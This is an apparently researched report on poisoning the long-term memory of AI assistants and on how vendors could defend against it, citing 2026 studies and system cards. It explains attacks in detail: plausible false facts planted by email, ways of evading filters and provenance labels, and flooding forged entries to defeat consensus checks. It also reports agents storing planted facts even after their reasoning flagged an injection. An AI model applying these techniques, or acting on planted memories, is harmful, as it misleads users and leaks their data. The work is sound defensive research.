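Dash and colleagues suggest checking entries when the agent writes them. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) did this with Aegis, open-source memory software from Karunanidhi's company, Quantify Labs. Aegis checks each entry's format, looks for passwords and other sensitive data, and searches for known injection phrases. It can also ask a language model to judge entries from untrusted sources. The full filter caught 83.2% of a standard set of indirect prompt injections. It also flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences written to contain words common in attacks.

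Karunanidhi then had a language model write 360 false memories, three for each of 120 questions about a user. Each was a short, ordinary chat. In one, the assistant tells the user that he has 15 Spotify playlists when he has 20. The filter blocked none of them. They made up only 1.2% of the stored entries, but the assistant's accuracy on the questions fell from 85% to 30%.

Only the number in the sentence about playlists is wrong, and a filter can't determine the right number from the text. As Karunanidhi points out, if the filter already had the right number, the assistant wouldn't need the memory. The experiment covers a single product, but the argument applies to any filter that checks only the text. The result is also unflattering to the company that published it, which makes it easier to believe.

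Checking for conflicts with existing memories, as Forcepoint proposes, could flag the playlist entry if an earlier one gave the number as 20. But people make and delete playlists, so the stored number sometimes has to be updated. A conflict shows that at least one entry is wrong or out of date, but not which one.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) gives a more harmful example. An attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed, the agent stores the new address, and the user's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker. Colleagues do sometimes change their addresses, but software could check this claim against the company's staff directory. When a fact has an official record, looking it up is likely to work better than any analysis of the wording. No such record exists for most of what people want an assistant to remember, such as which restaurants they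 like.

Some entries become harmful only after they are saved. In the *MemPoison* benchmark (2026), a filter that checks entries before they are saved receives the proposed entry, its source label and the current context, but not the future question that will retrieve it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built a newer benchmark, report that such filters admitted entries that did damage only in combination with others or after a later trigger.

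Filters can also make an assistant less useful to people who work in security. Karunanidhi tested two widely available detectors that flagged about 4% of ordinary memory entries, but 42.8% of harmless sentences containing attack-related words. An assistant using either detector would forget much of what a security engineer told it about her work. Aegis blocked much less ordinary conversation, refusing 109 of 124,462 chat exchanges because they seemed to contain passwords.

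Detection rates can depend on incidental features of the test attacks. Without the language model, Aegis still caught 62% of the indirect injections, but its rules for recognising injections caught none of them. All 155 catches came from the check for sensitive data, because the attacks in that set happened to contain text resembling passwords, which an attacker could leave out.

### Do models trained to ignore outside instructions do better?

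The MemGhost attack method tests whether filters or trained models can tell a poisoned memory from a real one. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write a single email that makes an agent save a false memory. The attack succeeds only if the agent's reply doesn't reveal what happened and the memory changes what the agent does in a later session. The model practised on an imitation personal agent that the researchers built, so it never needed to query the real targets.

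One target was Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material. It stored the false memory in 49.07% of cases. The training clearly didn't solve the problem, but we can't tell whether it helped, because the researchers give no rate for the same model without it. In this test, they also measured only whether the model stored the memory, not whether the memory had any effect later.

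The sample may also have favoured the attack. The researchers used 52 of their benchmark's 108 cases to train the email writer, and the 49.07% rate matches 53 out of 108. If they tested Meta-SecAlign on all 108, the email writer had already trained on nearly half of them. The paper is an unfinished preprint, with a placeholder still in its limitations section.

Separate detectors did badly against the same emails. DataSentinel, which screens incoming text, missed 91.59% of them. AgentDoG, which examines the full record of what an agent did, missed 93.46% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38% of those on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software.

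The tests on better-known models used 56 cases kept out of training. GPT-5.4 ran in OpenClaw and the Claude models ran in the agent built with Claude Code, so the results don't cover ChatGPT or the Claude app. The table gives results for an agent that checks the inbox on a schedule while the user is away. "Simple attack" is the most successful of five handwritten commands to save the memory silently.

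| Model | Simple attack, stored | MemGhost, stored | MemGhost, whole attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.6% | 92.9% | 80.4% |

When the user personally asked for an email summary, the whole attack still worked in 75.0% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 48.2% on Sonnet 4.6.

A vendor that tested only the simple commands would have concluded that GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 were immune. Both models seem to have learned to refuse text that looks like an attack. MemGhost's emails instead present the false memory as a routine update worth keeping, so the difficulty is again that the falsehood is plausible.

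Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done helped expose attacks, but often didn't stop the agent from storing the false memory. When the user's request included this instruction, GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but its reply usually revealed the attack, so the full attack succeeded in only 1.8%. Sonnet 4.5 revealed the attack less often, and the full attack succeeded in 19.6% of cases. The report only helps if the user reads it, and the false entry stays in memory until someone deletes it.

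### Can a rule in the prompt keep false memories out?

Writing a rule takes far less work than training a model. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested reminding the assistant, in text placed before and after the user's request, not to save rules from outside sources unless the user explicitly confirms. The reminder substantially reduced storage of such rules when the attack came in an image or a PDF. The reduction was smaller for plain text, the form most web pages and emails take.

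Anthropic includes rules of this kind in the instructions for Claude's memory tool, such as never storing commands word for word, according to Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*. Rehberger finds that planting instructions has become harder in models that reason before they answer, such as Claude Opus 4.7. However, Opus 4.7 called the memory tool with his fake facts in five of ten attempts.

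In all ten attempts, Opus's reasoning either identified a possible prompt injection or questioned whether to store the information, yet in half of them it stored it anyway. Ten attempts are too few for a reliable rate, but they do show that a model can recognise an attack without refusing it. A vendor could have ordinary software act on these warning signs, for example by blocking memory writes whenever the reasoning mentions a possible injection.

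### What do the developers' own tests show?

Developers publish some safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026. On a benchmark of indirect prompt injection by the security company Gray Swan, these are the chances that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

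| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% with a single attempt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against the Opus 5 browser agent in 129 test scenarios. These are Anthropic's figures for its own model, but they are much better than anything in the memory studies, which used older or weaker models. An Opus 5 agent might well store far fewer false memories than Sonnet 4.6 did.

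That assumption needs testing, however, because resistance varies a great deal with the setting. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts against the model failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

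Those safeguards did more for a later model. According to VentureBeat, they cut the success rate of attacks on the Opus 4.8 browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%. The low figures in a system card may therefore reflect the whole product, and a company that builds its own assistant on the same model won't necessarily get them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 is harder to compare because it covers only known attacks on connectors. MemGhost's results suggest that performance against known attacks may be a poor predictor of performance against new ones.

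A low success rate can also produce many poisoned memories when an attack reaches many people. If 100,000 assistants read the same poisoned page and each reading had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the attacker would plant about 200 memories.

Even if a model resists planted instructions, a separate memory system may decide what to store. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, with five memory systems that process a record of each session, including everything the agent read, after the session ends. In the session with the planted text, the agent carried out the attacker's instruction between 21% and 25% of the time, but four of the memory systems stored at least part of that text in about 98% of runs or more. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from the session, did so in 61%.

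An assistant can store a record of a suspicious email without treating its contents as true, and much of what the systems stored had no later effect. But in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system, the agent followed the planted instruction in at least one later session. In an assistant built this way, training the model that talks to the user has little effect on what gets written to memory, so a vendor would also have to screen the session record or train the model that condenses it.

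## If a bad memory is stored, can the vendor limit what it does?

A vendor can often keep a bad memory from doing harm if the software still has a record of where the memory came from. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tested GhostWriter, an attack that uses ordinary-looking emails to plant false entries in a personal assistant's memory. Across five agents and four models, the attack stored its entry about 98% of the time but changed the agent's behaviour only about 60% of the time. A vendor that can't keep more false entries out of memory can still try to reduce how often they change the agent's behaviour.

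Suppose an email says that a colleague, Priya, has a new address, and the assistant saves it. A month later, the user asks it to send Priya the draft budget. If the address is false and the assistant uses it, a stranger gets the budget. If the address is correct and the vendor's software ignores it, the budget goes to an inbox Priya no longer reads. A good restriction has to prevent both mistakes.

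### Labels that limit what a memory can decide

A provenance label can limit what a bad memory does only if software checks the label before the assistant acts. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) attaches a signed record to each memory, listing its writer, its trust level and the earlier entries it came from. Before a sensitive action, such as a bank transfer, software outside the model works out which memories supplied the details. Each tool has a separate rule listing the sources allowed to supply each detail. For example, a trusted bill or a new request from the user can set the recipient of a transfer, but a to-do item from an outside source can't.

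With the same kind of rule for email, the assistant could store the claim about Priya, but the software would stop it from sending the budget to the new address. The software could refuse the request, ask the user, or remove the claim from the context and have the model try again. It could also replace the address with one from a trusted source, such as the company's contact list. If Priya really has moved, the replacement works as long as the list is up to date. The check would not prevent the harm if the user asked the assistant for Priya's address and copied it into an email herself.

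Checking each detail separately keeps the assistant more useful than refusing every sensitive action once outside text is present. Ouyang and Hou compared the two approaches on 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material. Blanket refusal completed none of the actions the user wanted, while checking the details completed nine and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

Scripted cases show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how it performs with a real model. In a small live test, the researchers deliberately made an agent gullible and tried six combinations of banking task and attack. All six attacks succeeded without a defence, and none did with the check. The agent also completed four of the six user tasks with the check, up from two without it, because the software could substitute the correct payment details.

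### What happens when a summary loses its label?

Assistants often summarise and merge memories, and they must keep the label each time. Suppose the assistant condenses several emails into a note that Priya leads the Leeds project and uses the new address. If the software treats the note as the assistant's own work, it loses the record of the outside email. The new address then passes the recipient check, and the assistant sends the budget there.

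Ouyang and Hou reproduced this failure with a supplier's document that an agent summarised in one session and used in the next. A system that checked only who wrote each entry treated the summary as trusted and let the agent send an email it should have blocked. MemLineage had recorded that the summary came from the document, so it blocked the email. When they repeated the test with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

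Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often memory systems erase this distinction. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories, with the same claim appearing in both histories of a pair. In one history the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from existing memory products, and ran each set with seven models.

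In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system stored at least some claims as if they had more authority than their source allowed. The exception kept none of the claims from unauthorised sources. On average, the systems kept 26.0% of those claims, and about two-thirds of those kept had gained authority this way.

When the researchers gave models these memories without their labels, the models took an unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases on average. In a test of the whole process, from the original conversation to the final action, storing a label with each memory cut the rate of unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0.0%. The agents completed about 40% of legitimate tasks with or without labels, partly because the system sometimes hadn't stored or retrieved the necessary fact. The paired histories contain the same claim, so the test doesn't show how well the labelling would work against text written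 to fool it.

Asking the model to mention the source in the memory's text helps, but not enough. When Zhan and colleagues required the model to keep the claim, 55.8% of the claims from unauthorised sources gained authority. Also telling the model to preserve who said it, how certain they were and whether the user agreed reduced that to 9.9%. It is safer for the software to store the source label in a separate field that the model can't rewrite.

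Merged memories are harder to label because they have several sources. Ouyang and Hou give each entry a trust number from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external) and estimate how much each source, or parent, contributed to a new entry, as a weight w between 0 and 1. The software ignores parents whose weight is no higher than a threshold τ:

trust(new entry) = the highest trust number among parents with w > τ

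With τ at 0, any contribution from outside text marks the whole entry as untrusted, so Priya's role on the Leeds project gets the same label as her address. A higher threshold avoids this, but the entry can then lose the label when it shouldn't. Suppose the outside text's weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite. By the fifth version it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. If τ is 0.3, the software ignores the outside source and treats the entry as trusted. An attacker could get the same result sooner by surrounding the false claim with trusted material, which lowers the outside text's weight.

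A vendor could avoid much of this by never merging entries with different labels. Priya's role and her new address would then stay as two memories.

Labels also have to carry over to learned procedures. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent built new skills on harmful old ones. Removing only the old skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing the skills built on them recovered more, but a vendor can do that only if it has recorded which skills came from which.

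### Can a vendor hold outside memories in quarantine?

A label lets the assistant read an outside memory but limits what that memory can do. Quarantine keeps the memory out of the assistant's context until something approves it. The most detailed version is the typed-memory design that Zha and Wang published in May 2026. They wanted to stop worms, which are texts that make an agent save them and pass them to other agents.

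In their design, summaries, the model's own notes, tool outputs and outside content go into a store of candidates that the agent never loads automatically. The runtime, which is the software that runs the agent, promotes a candidate c to trusted memory only if it passes every part of this test:

Promote(c) = 1 ⇔ Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

A candidate memory must fit a fixed format, come from a permitted source and apply only where the policy allows. Its authority and lifetime must also stay within set limits. The model can propose a candidate but can't promote it to trusted memory. When the agent later uses trusted memory, the runtime loads only a fixed set of fields, never the original text.

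A name and an email address fit a contact format, so the claim about Priya would pass the first condition whether or not it was true. The source condition matters more. If the policy accepts contact changes from emails, the false address becomes a trusted memory. If it doesn't, the claim stays in quarantine and the budget goes to her old address. This stops the attack before the assistant uses the memory, but a genuine change has to wait until the user or a company directory confirms it.

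Zha and Wang report that the promotion checks rejected the worm text they tried to plant, but they give no figures. That text contained instructions, which a fixed format excludes, so the result doesn't show how well the design handles false claims that contain no instructions.

They accept, as a deliberate trade-off, that the design may make memory less expressive. A form can hold Priya's address, but probably not "Priya gets nervous before board meetings, so send her the slides early." Summaries of the user's own chats have to pass the same checks as outside content, so a vendor whose memory consists of free-form summaries would have to redesign the feature.

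### Facts that can't give instructions

A vendor could instead let outside memories supply facts but not instructions. This would have stopped the rules that Radware planted in ChatGPT, but it would not protect the budget, because Priya's supposed new address would count as a fact and the only instruction is the user's own request to send the email.

The rule is also hard to enforce just by telling the model to treat memories as information. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a prominent enough memory could override the user's explicit instructions and determine which tools the agent used.

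Moving memories out of the system prompt, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, may not help much either. Zha and Wang observed that agents obeyed planted text more often when it appeared in the user's part of the prompt than in the system prompt. They give no detailed figures and tested other agents, so the finding may not apply to Claude Code. But it suggests that the move is not enough if the memories end up where the model treats text as a request.

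A fixed format is more reliable because it has no place for an instruction, and software can reject any entry that doesn't fit. Even so, some facts work like instructions. "The user prefers the Grand Hotel" describes a preference, but it can decide which hotel the assistant books. A vendor therefore also has to limit which decisions an outside fact can influence. This requires labeling each fact with its source, so that the software can distinguish a preference the user stated from one that a hotel's website supplied.

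### Screening memories at retrieval

Unlike a filter that checks memories before the assistant saves them, a screen at retrieval can take the user's current request into account. The screen in *When Agents Remember Too Much* reviews each retrieved entry and removes any with hidden directives that could alter the agent's behaviour. A statement of Priya's new address contains no directive, so the screen would need another criterion to remove it.

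*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for that reason in the agent's other memories. The agent retrieves several memories related to the request, four in the main tests, and the model works out separately what each one would lead it to do. Software reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of people, things and relations, then discards any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest. It also saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". If the agent's final plan resembles a saved lesson, the agent has to revise the plan.

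The table shows how often an attack that planted entries directly in memory achieved its final goal. One agent answered questions about health records, and the other answered general questions. DPR and REALM are methods of finding relevant memories.

| Model and search method | Health records, no defence | Health records, A-MemGuard | General questions, no defence | General questions, A-MemGuard |
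|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% | 36.17% | 36.00% | 23.25% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% | 36.17% | 48.14% | 42.85% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% | 12.77% | 28.18% | 17.99% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% | 6.38% | 53.84% | 34.37% |

Wei and colleagues claim a reduction of more than 95%. That matches the retrieval stage on health records, where attack success fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but none of the final results in the table fell that much. Against a different attack that used ordinary-looking queries, the average success rate fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama. These reductions are useful, but accuracy on ordinary health-record questions also fell in three of the four set-ups.

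The method suits an agent that has handled many similar tasks, because a poisoned example stands out among good ones. It is much less suited to plain facts. *When Agents Remember Too Much* calls it inapplicable to fact-based memory, which has no comparable lines of reasoning to check against each other. The assistant may have only one entry for Priya's address, especially if it overwrote the old one. *MemForm*, which adapted A-MemGuard for its tests, skips the check when there is only one record. If the old address is still there, the two entries conflict, but a real change of address would create the same conflict.

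A-MemGuard depends heavily on having other memories to compare. In its own results for one health-record set-up, the attack succeeded 42.13% of the time when the agent compared two memories and only 4.25% when it compared eight. The defence also assumes that most of those memories are genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the memory with forged entries that agree with one another. Five emails about Priya's new address could make the false address the majority view. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, proposes checking both the text and the metadata (the information stored about each entry) for signs of such coordination. That might catch the five emails, but a single email would show no coordination to detect.

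### Asking before the assistant acts

The assistant could also ask the user just before it sends the budget. This should take far fewer questions than asking about every memory, and the user can see what is at stake. In one version of the design by Jiang and colleagues, the software checks whether the user has approved that exact value for that tool. If not, it asks once and remembers the answer. Approving Priya's new address for email would not approve it for sharing files.

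The user can stop the harm by noticing that the address is wrong. But few people remember their colleagues' addresses, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved plainly dangerous commands. The question should therefore show the old address next to the new one and identify an email as the source of the change. A mistaken approval would also cover later emails to the same address, so approvals should expire.

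If the company has a contact list, the software could check that first and ask only when the address doesn't match.

### Should vendors close the exits first?

The vendor can block the ways stolen data could get out, for example with rules about links. This addresses the worst harm researchers have demonstrated and leaves memory working as before. It also doesn't require the vendor to decide which memories are true, so there is a good case for doing it first.

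Radware showed that ChatGPT could collect email addresses from a victim's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same attack to each address. The theft and the spread both relied on ChatGPT opening the attacker's links, so an effective restriction on opening links should stop both.

But a rule about links would not protect the budget, because the assistant emails it from the user's own account, at her request, to an address it treats as Priya's. To prevent this, the vendor has to check recipients as well as links. Wrong contacts are probably the easiest remaining problem to fix, because the vendor can check a specific action and often has an official record to compare it with.

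Blocking the routes by which data can leave doesn't stop a false medical history, like the one Radware planted, from affecting the assistant's answers. Checks on sensitive actions may not help either, because Ouyang and Hou deliberately let untrusted memories inform answers to ordinary questions. A vendor could count health advice as a sensitive action or quarantine health information from outside sources until the user confirms it. It should at least tell the user when an answer relies on a document she shared, so she can check it.

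Biased recommendations are harder to contain. If a travel company plants a memory that it is a trusted source, the assistant may mention it first whenever the user plans a trip. Each answer looks reasonable, and there is no correct travel company to check it against. The vendor could quarantine the entry to keep it out of those answers, or have the software ignore outside preferences whenever the user asks for a recommendation. Both defenses require the memory to be labeled as coming from outside, and one planted through a "Summarize with AI" link may not have that label.

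## What do the restrictions cost in personalisation?

If outside writes were restricted, users would lose some memories that vendors now advertise. An assistant connected to someone's inbox can often look a fact up again instead of storing it, which reduces the loss. Two studies from 2026 found that defences against memory poisoning usually do little harm to an agent's ordinary work, but neither tested a rule that refuses every outside write.

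### Which features depend on outside writes?

Google heavily promotes personalisation based on material in other apps. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes buying tyres for the family minivan. Gemini suggested an all-weather set because it found road trips in Google Photos, read the number plate from a picture and worked out the exact version of the van from Gmail. Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* announces the feature's extension to free users in the United States.

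Gemini may not need to write to memory for any of this. Google says the software selects relevant pieces of a user's emails and photos and puts them into the model's context, a process Google calls "context packing". If Google banned outside writes, Gemini could still find the number plate as long as Photos stayed connected.

Looking a fact up is also somewhat safer than storing a copy. The software can identify which email the fact came from, and a later correction will be in the same inbox. But the assistant can find a forged email as easily as a genuine one, so it may still give the user a false date. Lookup mainly helps afterwards, because deleting the email removes the false date, unless the assistant also draws on the chat in which it read the email.

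Other memories are harder to replace. If a user uploads a colleague's file containing a deadline only once, the assistant may be unable to find the deadline later, although ChatGPT can go back to files in a user's Library. A preference that shows only across hundreds of emails would take a lot of work to infer again for each question. But such inferences are unreliable. Woodward warns that Gemini may find hundreds of photos from a golf course and conclude that the user loves golf, when he only goes there because of his son.

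The restrictions would affect imports most, because an import is an outside write that the user requests. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* advertises an import that takes less than a minute. The user pastes Anthropic's prompt into her old assistant, then pastes the reply into Claude's memory settings. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* lists the feature for every plan from Free to Enterprise. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives similar steps for Gemini. Sanglaji adds that users can upload their full chat history, so that Gemini can plan a Barcelona trip around the neighbourhood they chose with another assistant. If someone had poisoned the old assistant's memory, the import could copy the false entries into the new one.

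OpenAI already gives up some of these memories. It warns in *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* that some app calls, sensitive sources, research workflows and connected content can stop ChatGPT from saving new memories. This restriction may be a later form of the separation between connectors and memory that Radware found in 2025. For Gmail, Calendar and Drive, OpenAI says only that saving a new memory depends on the source, the workflow and product restrictions, so a user can't easily predict whether ChatGPT will remember a flight date from her inbox.

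The table shows what she would lose under each kind of restriction.

| Memory | Block outside writes | Ask before saving | Store with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight date in an airline's email | The assistant has to search the inbox again, and can't if she disconnects it | One question | Available for answers, but can't by itself change a booking |
| Deadline in a shared file | Lost unless she types it or the assistant keeps the file | One question | Available for answers and reminders |
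| Preference inferred from connected apps | Lost unless the assistant infers it again | A question about something she never said | Available, but may not influence recommendations |
| Memory from another assistant | The whole import | One approval for a long list, or dozens of questions | Available, with limits until she confirms it |

### How a block can lose the user's own words

A block on memory writes that lasts for the rest of a conversation also stops the assistant from saving what the user types after outside content arrives. That could be a large share of what people want an assistant to remember. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks which equipment she needs for underwater flash photography. ChatGPT knows her camera and housing from earlier chats, so it can name a compatible part. Its answer also cites several shops' websites, so under a strict block ChatGPT could not save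 anything she mentioned afterwards, such as having sold one of her lights.

A vendor could avoid much of this loss by having a separate model write the memories from only the messages the user typed. Everything in that model's context would be trusted, so its output would be too. But people often answer in fragments, and "Yes, the second one" makes no sense without the assistant's list of options, which may have come from a website.

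OpenAI's own measurements show that better memory makes a noticeable difference, but not how much of that difference depends on outside material. OpenAI says factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Both the 2025 and 2026 versions saved details without being asked. OpenAI's examples mostly concern things users said in their chats, so a vendor might keep most of the improvement even if it refused to save facts from emails and files.

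### What did GhostWriter and AM-Sentry show?

*When Agents Remember Too Much* measures the benefits and drawbacks of restricting memory. The researchers gave five agents a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. They then tried the GhostWriter attack in 16 scenarios, using malicious emails and invitations. One version of each message contained orders, such as to copy an outside address on all client emails. The other politely introduced the address as that of a new colleague who handles records.

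The agents were A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS. Each ran on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without a defence, attacks were stored about 98% of the time on average and changed behaviour about 60% of the time. ExpeL was the most resistant because it stores past action plans and uses them as examples rather than facts. Attacks changed its behaviour 28% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

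Ordinary injection filters rarely detected the polite messages. DataFilter detected neither the polite messages nor the orders. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, detected 85% of the orders but only 6% of the polite messages.

The researchers' defence, AM-Sentry, has a saving policy with three levels of strictness and an optional screen that checks memories when the agent retrieves them. At level 1, a model decides only whether an entry looks useful. At level 2, it scores the entry from 0 to 1 for future usefulness (u), reliability (r), type (t) and origin (o). Ordinary software then calculates two numbers:

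U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

U measures how useful the entry is, and V measures how dangerous it is. The software saves the entry only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

These formulas help explain why level 2 still lets most attacks through. An instruction has a type score of 1.0 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so V is 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 and the software refuses the entry. Contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so a new address from the same sender gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Plain facts score 0 from any source. Level 2 can therefore refuse a false fact or address for being useless, but never for being dangerous, so it can let through a false address for a colleague because it looks useful.

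Level 3 uses a seven-item checklist that includes whether the entry contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. The software rejects any entry that the model flags as something that could change the agent's behaviour, whatever its other scores. A second model checks for signs that the text manipulated the first. The retrieval screen has similar criteria. It drops hidden instructions, unverifiable claims from untrusted outsiders, and entries that contradict trusted information, so it could also catch a false address.

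The table covers the polite messages, which were harder to detect. The figures without the screen count entries that reached memory, while those with the screen count attacks that changed the agent's behaviour. The task results are for A-Mem.

| Configuration | Attack success | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Nearly all stored with Gemini, about 97% with GPT and 80% with DeepSeek | GPT chose the right tool less often, and Llama blocked many legitimate memories |
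| Level 2 | 70–84% stored with Gemini, 71% at the lowest with GPT, little change with DeepSeek | Graded answers sometimes better than with no defence |
| Level 3 | 15% stored on average, but 77% with Llama | Answers slightly worse |
| Level 1 with screen | Much better than level 1 alone | Answers slightly worse with most models |
| Level 2 with screen | About the same as level 1 with screen | Answers slightly worse with most models |
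| Level 3 with screen | Below 12% on average for each model except Llama, at 20% | Answers slightly worse with most models |

"Slightly worse" mostly means a loss of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. That is a small loss for cutting successful attacks from about 60% to below 12%. But the results depend heavily on which model does the checking. Llama, the smallest of the four, let through most attacks at level 3 and also lost legitimate memories, so a vendor that saves money on this model could end up with both weak protection and worse personalisation.

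ExpeL also tended to do worse as the policy became stricter. The researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. Their attackers didn't know about the defence, but a persistent attacker could write emails with the checklist in mind.

The simulated week also leaves out much of what matters for personalisation. All five sample events in the paper come from inside the user's company, and AM-Sentry gives internal messages an origin score of 0.8. If the other events are similar, the test does little to show whether the defence would keep a genuine message from an airline or a new supplier. A complete block on outside writes would have left the agents with almost nothing to remember, because they learned everything about the week from emails and calendar events, most of which other people would have written.

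### What is the price when nobody attacks?

Users live with a defence's drawbacks every day but rarely benefit from it. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured these everyday drawbacks using LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations with questions about their content. Bhowmik ran every defence three times on five 150-turn conversations, with 255 questions in total. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the memories, answered the questions and did any checking that needed a model.

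One defence searched each turn for eight patterns typical of injections. A provenance rule blocked turns that didn't come from the user. Anomaly detection used the model to check whether each turn looked suspicious, and a reranker used it to decide whether to trust each memory the agent retrieved.

| Defence | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens | Harmless material withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | +0.7 points | 0% | None |
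| Provenance rule | +0.8 points | 0% | None |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 points | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Reranker | +0.6 points | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories |
| All four together | +4.7 points | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns and 1.3% of retrieved memories |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, but the 95% intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points either way, so a loss of a point or two could have gone unnoticed. The apparent gain from anomaly detection probably isn't real. Blocking one turn changes which memories the model extracts from later turns, and the result for one conversation changed by 9 points under the provenance rule even though that rule blocked nothing.

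The average also doesn't show how often the reranker withheld memories. It removed at least one for 14.9% of questions. An annotator reviewed 50 of these removals and found only 2 justified. Another 26 took away a memory relevant to the question, although only 3 of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The reranker judged each memory without seeing the question or the original conversation, so it treated harmless fragments as suspicious. Vendors can easily overlook this problem because users might never notice that the assistant left something out.

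The study's main limitation is that its data gave the provenance rule nothing to block. LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from, so the software counted every turn as the user's. The study therefore found no loss from the rule, but it didn't measure what users would lose if a vendor blocked emails, files and web pages from memory.

### How could a vendor measure the missing cost?

A fair test needs harmless outside content that the user depends on. Karunanidhi noticed that an earlier experiment lacked this. Nearly everything labelled untrusted was malicious, so a system could rank untrusted memories lower without losing anything useful. Karunanidhi then added a case in which most untrusted content was harmless, and the defence still worked. In a harder case, the fact needed for the answer came from an untrusted source.

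This kind of ranking can put outdated information first, because an untrusted memory can't outrank even a moderately similar trusted one. Suppose a user types that she is flying on the 12th, and the airline later emails that the flight has moved to the 14th. When she asks for the date, the assistant finds her outdated note first.

The *MemPoison* benchmark includes a control called RejectAll, which refuses every proposed memory and so shows what is lost when an assistant has no memories. To measure the effect of a complete block on outside writes, a vendor could change the control to refuse only outside memories, then run it on several weeks of ordinary email and files.

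Restrictions on using memories need the same kind of test. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tests a data-theft detector on harmless sessions with 13 models. The detector flags any agent that recalls a stored fact and then sends a message, which is also how Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro normally handle a request to email the team about a deadline. A theft and an ordinary email differ only in the recipient's address, which the detector ignores. A vendor could avoid many of these false alarms by checking the recipient instead.

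Some restrictions appear to have little downside. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* reports that agents remained useful when reminded not to save outside rules without confirmation. The record-keeping in Ouyang and Hou's design adds less than a millisecond per operation, so users wouldn't notice a delay. The larger drawback of labels is that they limit what the assistant may do with the memories.

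### Ten memories from one week

Hannah, a hypothetical user, is planning a trip to Porto, applying for a grant and having her kitchen rebuilt. In one week, her assistant comes across ten things it could save.

| | Candidate memory | Origin | Genuine or poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hannah is vegetarian | She typed it | Genuine |
| 2 | She works from home on Fridays | She typed it | Genuine |
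| 3 | Her son is allergic to nuts | She typed it | Genuine |
| 4 | Her flight has moved to the 14th | Airline's email | Genuine |
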